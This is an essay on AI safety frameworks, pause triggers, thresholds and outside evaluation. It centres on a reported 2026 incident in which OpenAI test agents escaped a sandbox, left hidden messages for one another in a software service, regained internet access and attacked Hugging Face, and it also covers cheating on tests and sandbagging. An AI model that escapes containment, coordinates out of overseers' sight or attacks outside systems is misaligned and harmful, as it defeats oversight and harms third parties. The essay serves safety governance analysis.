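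The safeguards seem to have improved. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed these tests itself, and it attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running alignment projects, so the pause can't explain all of the improvement.

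A pause at an AI research threshold would probably be much more disruptive than OpenAI's pause over Astra. OpenAI knew how to build most of the safeguards it needed for Astra, such as better isolation and monitoring, and could confirm the model's ability by checking whether its attacks worked. Nobody has a similar list of safeguards for a superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI also continued smaller-scale training throughout, which a full halt would have stopped.

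### Lost benefits and delayed safety research

The longer a halt lasts, the more people lose by it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even if a two-year halt only postponed such cures, people who died during those two years would never benefit. Amodei still concludes that companies must slow down, partly because AI has been advancing much faster since about summer 2026.

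A company can reduce this downside by diverting compute from customers to safety, as in Gan's model. Diverting it from capabilities research delays new capabilities, but gives safety researchers more time to learn before each one arrives. Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing a fixed share of compute to safety research before anyone knows how well it will work, unless the research also makes models more capable. This supports early commitments to fund safety work, but is little evidence for or against a halt.

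A halt can also delay safety research, because researchers need strong models to study. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped using frontier models on its research computers for any work where they could run code or use internet tools. It then moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. A developer should plan this order in advance, so that safety experiments that could help end the halt don't have to wait behind other work.

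### Ground lost to rivals

A company's risk of falling behind when it pauses depends on the size of its lead and the length of the pause. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival can pause for two weeks and stay ahead. If it pauses for six months, the rival could end up three months ahead.

OpenAI's framework allows for this by letting the company lower its safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones, as long as OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and share information to show that its own safeguards remain stronger. The clause covers systems a rival has developed but not released, although the company's summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only releases.

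These conditions prevent OpenAI from using a rumour as an excuse to weaken its safeguards. If two companies both had this clause, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's. But if a third company had no such rule, both could weaken their safeguards to just above that company's level. The clause also works badly when the safeguard is a halt in development. Almost any safeguard is more protective than none, so if a careless rival continued development, OpenAI could resume with far weaker protection than it had thought necessary.

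AI research is also harder to observe than a released product. A rival can automate its research in secret, so it is hard to confirm rigorously that it has done so. If OpenAI applied the clause strictly, it might be unable to use the clause until long after losing the lead.

Concern about rivals was also one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The company had hoped its thresholds would persuade other developers and governments to act, but it found them far more ambiguous than expected. When it added safeguards as a precaution, its uncertainty made it hard to convince anyone else that they were necessary. Meanwhile, government policy had shifted towards competition and economic growth.

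Anthropic had been able to put in place the safeguards for its third safety level, which mainly dealt with chemical and biological weapons. It thought the higher levels might be impossible to reach alone, and cited RAND's judgment that security at level 5 is "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It therefore separated what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the old policy presented some of these industry recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

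Anthropic's reasons are good when applied to security but weaker when applied to a halt. One company can always stop training, even if it can't build defences that don't yet exist. But it can't ensure on its own that stopping reduces the total risk. Anthropic worries that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It says this situation had not yet arisen when it wrote the policy.

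The new policy still includes two promises to delay models that cross the automated R&D threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has doubtful safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

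The AI Futures Project partly answers the worry about rivals by arguing that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This strengthens the case for a rule that covers all American developers, but not the case for a single company acting alone when its nearest rival is also American.

### False alarms and trust

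Even a good trigger will produce many false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous, and the trigger goes off for 95% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. Of every 1,000 models, it would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag 190, so only one alarm in five would be right.

Outsiders may never learn which warnings were right. If a company halts before a model causes harm, people can see what the company gave up but not whether the halt prevented a catastrophe. After several such halts, employees and politicians might stop believing the warnings, and the company might raise its threshold just as the danger became real.

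OpenAI could confirm its warning about Astra within weeks because the model produced working attacks. At an AI research threshold, the evidence may remain as ambiguous as it was for Anthropic's biology safeguards. A company can limit the damage by saying from the start that it is acting on uncertainty, as OpenAI did when it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level. The warning would then still be accurate if the model turned out to be harmless.

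A company can also lose trust by breaking a promise that proves too hard to keep. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats Anthropic's rewrite of the policy as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if that would be dangerous. A developer should therefore be careful about promising an unconditional halt if it would stop only when its rivals did too. A conditional promise is weaker, but people can rely on it if the conditions are clear.

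### Acting in stages

Safeguards differ greatly in how long they take to install and how bad a false alarm would be, so a single trigger is a poor fit for all of them. The table applies the earlier illustration, with its twofold error, to three safeguards. The one-month figure for isolation and monitoring is a guess based on Astra.

| Safeguard | Time to install | Latest safe start | Cost if the alarm is false |
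|---|---|---|---|
| Security against states | 24 months | 1.6 hours, already passed | High, but the security still protects against theft |
| Better isolation and monitoring | About a month | 136 hours | Some computing power and delayed work |
| Halt to development | Days | About 165 hours, or the last measurable threshold if that is lower | Lost benefits and ground lost to rivals |

These are the latest starting points, not the best ones. Monitoring is cheap and fairly easy to reverse, so a developer should start it well before 136 hours. Starting security work early also shortens a later halt. A developer that can't continue until its security is ready would halt for 24 months if it started that work at the trigger, but for 12 if it started a year earlier.

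Both companies' frameworks already contain parts of this approach. OpenAI treats its High level for AI research as a time to prepare for the Critical level, and Anthropic suggests earlier thresholds with milder measures. Anthropic's sabotage reports served much the same purpose.

Stages are dangerous because each one makes it easier to continue. A company that has just spent heavily on monitoring will want to believe that monitoring is enough, and it can always add another small safeguard instead of halting. It should therefore set the trigger for the halt at the same time as the first stage, while the halt is still distant and the company has less to lose by agreeing to it.

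## How the strategy can give false reassurance

A developer can follow the strategy and still believe that its models are safer than they are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed the last measurable threshold, and the test misses 40% of the models that have. If the test never flags a model that hasn't crossed the threshold, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.12/0.82, or about 15%. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't justify treating the chance as zero.

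### A trigger that never goes off

Testers can miss an ability because they try the model under the wrong conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened in the company's July cybersecurity tests. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate found a way to leave messages for one another in a service that supplied software to their test computers. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and pooled their computing power. According to OpenAI, this took their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Testing one agent at a time would have missed the difference.

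The scores also didn't reveal that the models could break into another company. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grading program also checked their method. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face, which gained them no points.

A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the July agents did this, since they were trying to raise their scores. But some of them read the test's published paper and code and reasoned about how the grader worked, and a model would need much the same skill to fail a test convincingly.

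Measurement error can hide that a model has crossed the threshold, even when the model performs at its full ability. With the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible, a model with a measured horizon of 30 hours could have a true horizon of 69 hours, well above a trigger set at 52 hours.

The best protection against these problems is a stricter standard for concluding that a model is below the threshold. Testers should let agents work in groups and check for sandbagging, and the developer should have to show that the whole error range falls below the threshold. Accidents should also count, so if a model shows an ability by breaking out of a test, no score is needed to confirm it.

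Better tests might not have changed much in July. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI still had to decide what this evidence meant under its own rules.

### OpenAI and its own red line

Under OpenAI's framework, the promise to halt applies at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

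OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Four days later, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts thought the models had already crossed the threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the internal model met the criteria. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the rule supported this, because the models had worked through a weekend and combined several unknown flaws.

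The founder also thought this was debatable. The first condition requires flaws of every severity, and the break-in may not have involved the most serious kinds, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. The second condition fits the break-in better because it doesn't require a range of flaws. But it is still unclear whether Hugging Face was defended well enough to qualify, and how to treat a model that picked its target without anyone telling it to.

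OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the Critical standard. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a review with outside advisers, oversight from a board committee and a public technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, but did not mention the unreleased research model that had led the break-in. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating Critical. This implies that it had not designated the research model Critical, but OpenAI did not explain why in either announcement.

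OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing research and training and isolating the research model's weights. It therefore took some of the steps that a Critical rating would have required, but without accepting that its rule required them. A company can end such voluntary steps at any time.

The two sides had already argued about the High level. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had released another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, though it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The July models worked on their own for days. OpenAI later acknowledged that neither its usual protections for customers nor its monitoring of models' reasoning had covered the tests in which the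 break-in began.

An ambiguous rule gives an advantage to whoever interprets it. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, but each of three reasonable readings of the threshold has a 20% chance of wrongly placing the model below it. If the errors are independent, a company that can choose a reading after seeing the results has a 49% chance of finding at least one that clears its model.

The best remedy is to name an evaluator in advance and let them decide. An easier one is to add worked examples to the rule. For example, OpenAI could state now whether a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would count as Critical.

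### Precise wording without a test

In December 2025 the risk-management group SaferAI published ratings of twelve companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention what the criterion covers, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. One or two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them. The scores cover only what the companies promised in their frameworks, not what the companies did.

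Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and OpenAI was second, at 33%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%. The table shows the criteria that are most relevant to a trigger.

| Company | Thresholds defined in words | Thresholds defined in numbers | Schedule for testing | Promise to halt if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
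| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Google | 25% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 25% | 10% | 0% | 50% |

These scores cover all of a company's risks together. Stelling and colleagues did not score AI research thresholds separately, but they did comment on some of them. They singled out OpenAI's fivefold speed-up as one of the few thresholds with a number. Google had become vaguer, as an earlier version of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the later one has no number. xAI left out automated AI research without explaining why.

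A number can make a threshold look testable when it isn't. OpenAI earned credit for its factor of five even though its framework doesn't explain how to measure it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria record whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. A company could therefore score well with thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model. The ratings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's scores refer to a policy it replaced in February 2026.

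Developers could fix much of this by publishing a test for each threshold, the range in which the test works, and the date it last gave a clear result. Where no test exists, they should say so. Readers would then know which thresholds anyone can monitor.

### When "strongest" becomes a label

A safeguard is strong only in relation to a particular model, so a company that has installed its strongest safeguards may wrongly treat the job as finished. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the July tests, but the agents combined several unknown flaws to get out.

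The repairs also gave false reassurance, because the people making them fixed the faults they knew about without knowing what the agents were doing. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the service they used for messages and caused an outage. OpenAI's security team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and other credentials, and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding, agents regained internet access and started a new message board. Another team had seen agents posting messages and using the internet without permission in late May, but the people handling the outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

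Checks after an incident can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve those monitors, so the result is better evidence of how well they would catch a repeat than of how well they would catch something new.

A developer can avoid the fixed label if it defines its safeguards by their results instead of listing measures. For example, it could require that monitors catch 99% of staged violations by its newest model, and repeat the test for each successor. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for setting such numerical standards for safeguards against misuse.

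One of OpenAI's new rules is closer to what the strategy needs. When a monitor raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whatever the model's general ability, but it only works if the monitor detects the problem.

### When nobody has to look again

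A company can cross a threshold only once. After OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity, its framework has no higher level for a later model to reach, so no further crossing would force a decision. The strategy has the same gap, so several model generations after the trigger, a developer could still be relying on the argument it wrote for the first model.

OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

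An expiry date on every approval would close the gap. If time horizons double every *d* months, and a developer wants a new review whenever they have grown by a factor of *k*, an approval should last:

*T* = *d* × log₂ *k*

Horizons now double every 3.6 months, so an approval that allows for 50% growth would last about two months. If they began doubling every 1.8 months, the approval would last about one month.

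Some frameworks already include a schedule for tests. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate models at least every six months, and the Korean company Naver every three months or after a sixfold gain in performance. Anthropic's 2025 policy earned its 100% by tying tests to both time and computing power. An expiry date would be stricter. If a company misses a scheduled test, the old approval stays in force while the company catches up, but an expired approval would stop the work until somebody renewed it. Developers do not seem to have tried expiry dates yet.

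After capability tests stop working, reviewers could still count the staged violations that monitors caught, look at incidents since the last approval and check how much of the AI's work people had reviewed. After the break-in, OpenAI went through its paused research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. That was a real duty to reassess, but it arose from an emergency, and the company approved its own restarts.

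### A proxy below its limit

A company that stays under a limit on compute or perplexity can truthfully say it is following the rule, and people may conclude that its models are low-risk. The July break-in is a reason to doubt that conclusion. The research model that led it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. If regulators had set a limit on scale just above Sol, the research model would probably have fallen under it.

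This comparison needs care because Sol agents also took part by reproducing one of the attacks and copying some private data. But perplexity limits have a similar weakness. Ivanov estimated that progress would continue at about half its usual pace under a fixed limit, so a model's compliance would become less reassuring every year.

The remedy is that crossing a proxy's limit should trigger safeguards, but staying below it should never count as evidence of safety or excuse a developer from testing. This makes the proxy less convenient, since models just below the limit still need testing. Regulators could still exempt models far below it, such as those that used a hundredth of the compute.

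### Higher tiers that exist only on paper

A company that writes higher tiers nobody can test also gives false reassurance. People who read that it has a tier for superhuman AI researchers may assume that somebody would notice if a model reached it. But the company could report for years that no model had, and nobody could prove it wrong.

Such tiers do make developers prepare, which is a good defence of them. OpenAI wrote the first version of its framework in December 2023, long before its models came near the Critical level for cybersecurity. When it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it already had a definition and a rule to apply. Because OpenAI had published the tier, its critics could also point to a specific promise in July.

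Developers can also revise a tier. In its comparison of early policies, METR notes that companies may update them as they learn more about the risks and improve their tests. A tier that has no test today might therefore gain one before a model reaches it.

A new test came later in cybersecurity, where people can check whether an attack works. This is less likely for superhuman AI research, because the tests get worse as the capability level rises. The hope of a future test is therefore mostly not a good reason to use the strategy, though the argument from preparation still holds.

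Companies can also revise tiers to suit themselves. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the cybersecurity ones, and that xAI dropped the thresholds from the final version. Anthropic narrowed the insider threats covered by one of its security standards a week before it released a model that required that standard. Such changes may reflect what a company has learned, but outsiders can't tell unless it gives reasons. Anthropic explained its reasons at length when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

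The strategy's false reassurance is probably more dangerous than that of an untestable tier, because a finished list of safeguards misleads people about models the company is already using rather than models that may never arrive. A developer could reduce both problems by defining its next tier as a duty instead of a level of ability, so that the tier could take effect without anyone having to recognise a superhuman researcher. For example, after a model crosses the last measurable threshold, the developer would have to renew its approval every two months and persuade an outside evaluator each time.

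### How well outside checks have worked

Outside evaluators have already gained access to several companies. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how the models behaved in the Hugging Face incident and published a report on the same day as OpenAI's. METR also estimated Anthropic's pace of progress, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. The public learned far more from these investigations than it could from the companies' frameworks, but the companies kept the power to decide whether a threshold had been crossed.

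The frameworks do little to protect outside evaluators' work. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed its procedures for assessing a model without checking whether the company's conclusion was correct.

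Using several triggers, any one of which activates the safeguards, could make a missed crossing much less likely. If three triggers each miss 20% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of dangerous models will get past all three. But the errors may have a common cause. If 10% of dangerous models can hide their abilities from every test, at least 10% will get past all three triggers, however well the triggers detect the rest. More triggers also bring more false alarms. Three independent triggers that each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models would together flag 27%.

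The strategy should therefore use triggers that would fail for different reasons. A capability test, a measure of the pace of progress and a rule about incidents would make a better set than three benchmarks. OpenAI's experience supports this, since it stopped some research work immediately after the break-in, about two weeks before its test results caused alarm about Astra.

Public reporting has had the weakest results. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it did not require OpenAI to report this one. LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach met the definitions in that law or in similar laws in New York and Illinois. The public found out because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI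 has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although lawyers have not yet established what counts as a violation. OpenAI's official framework under this California law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which only partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, the document that contains the promise to halt at Critical. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore carry no penalty. A developer that wants its halt to be binding should put it in the framework that regulators can enforce.
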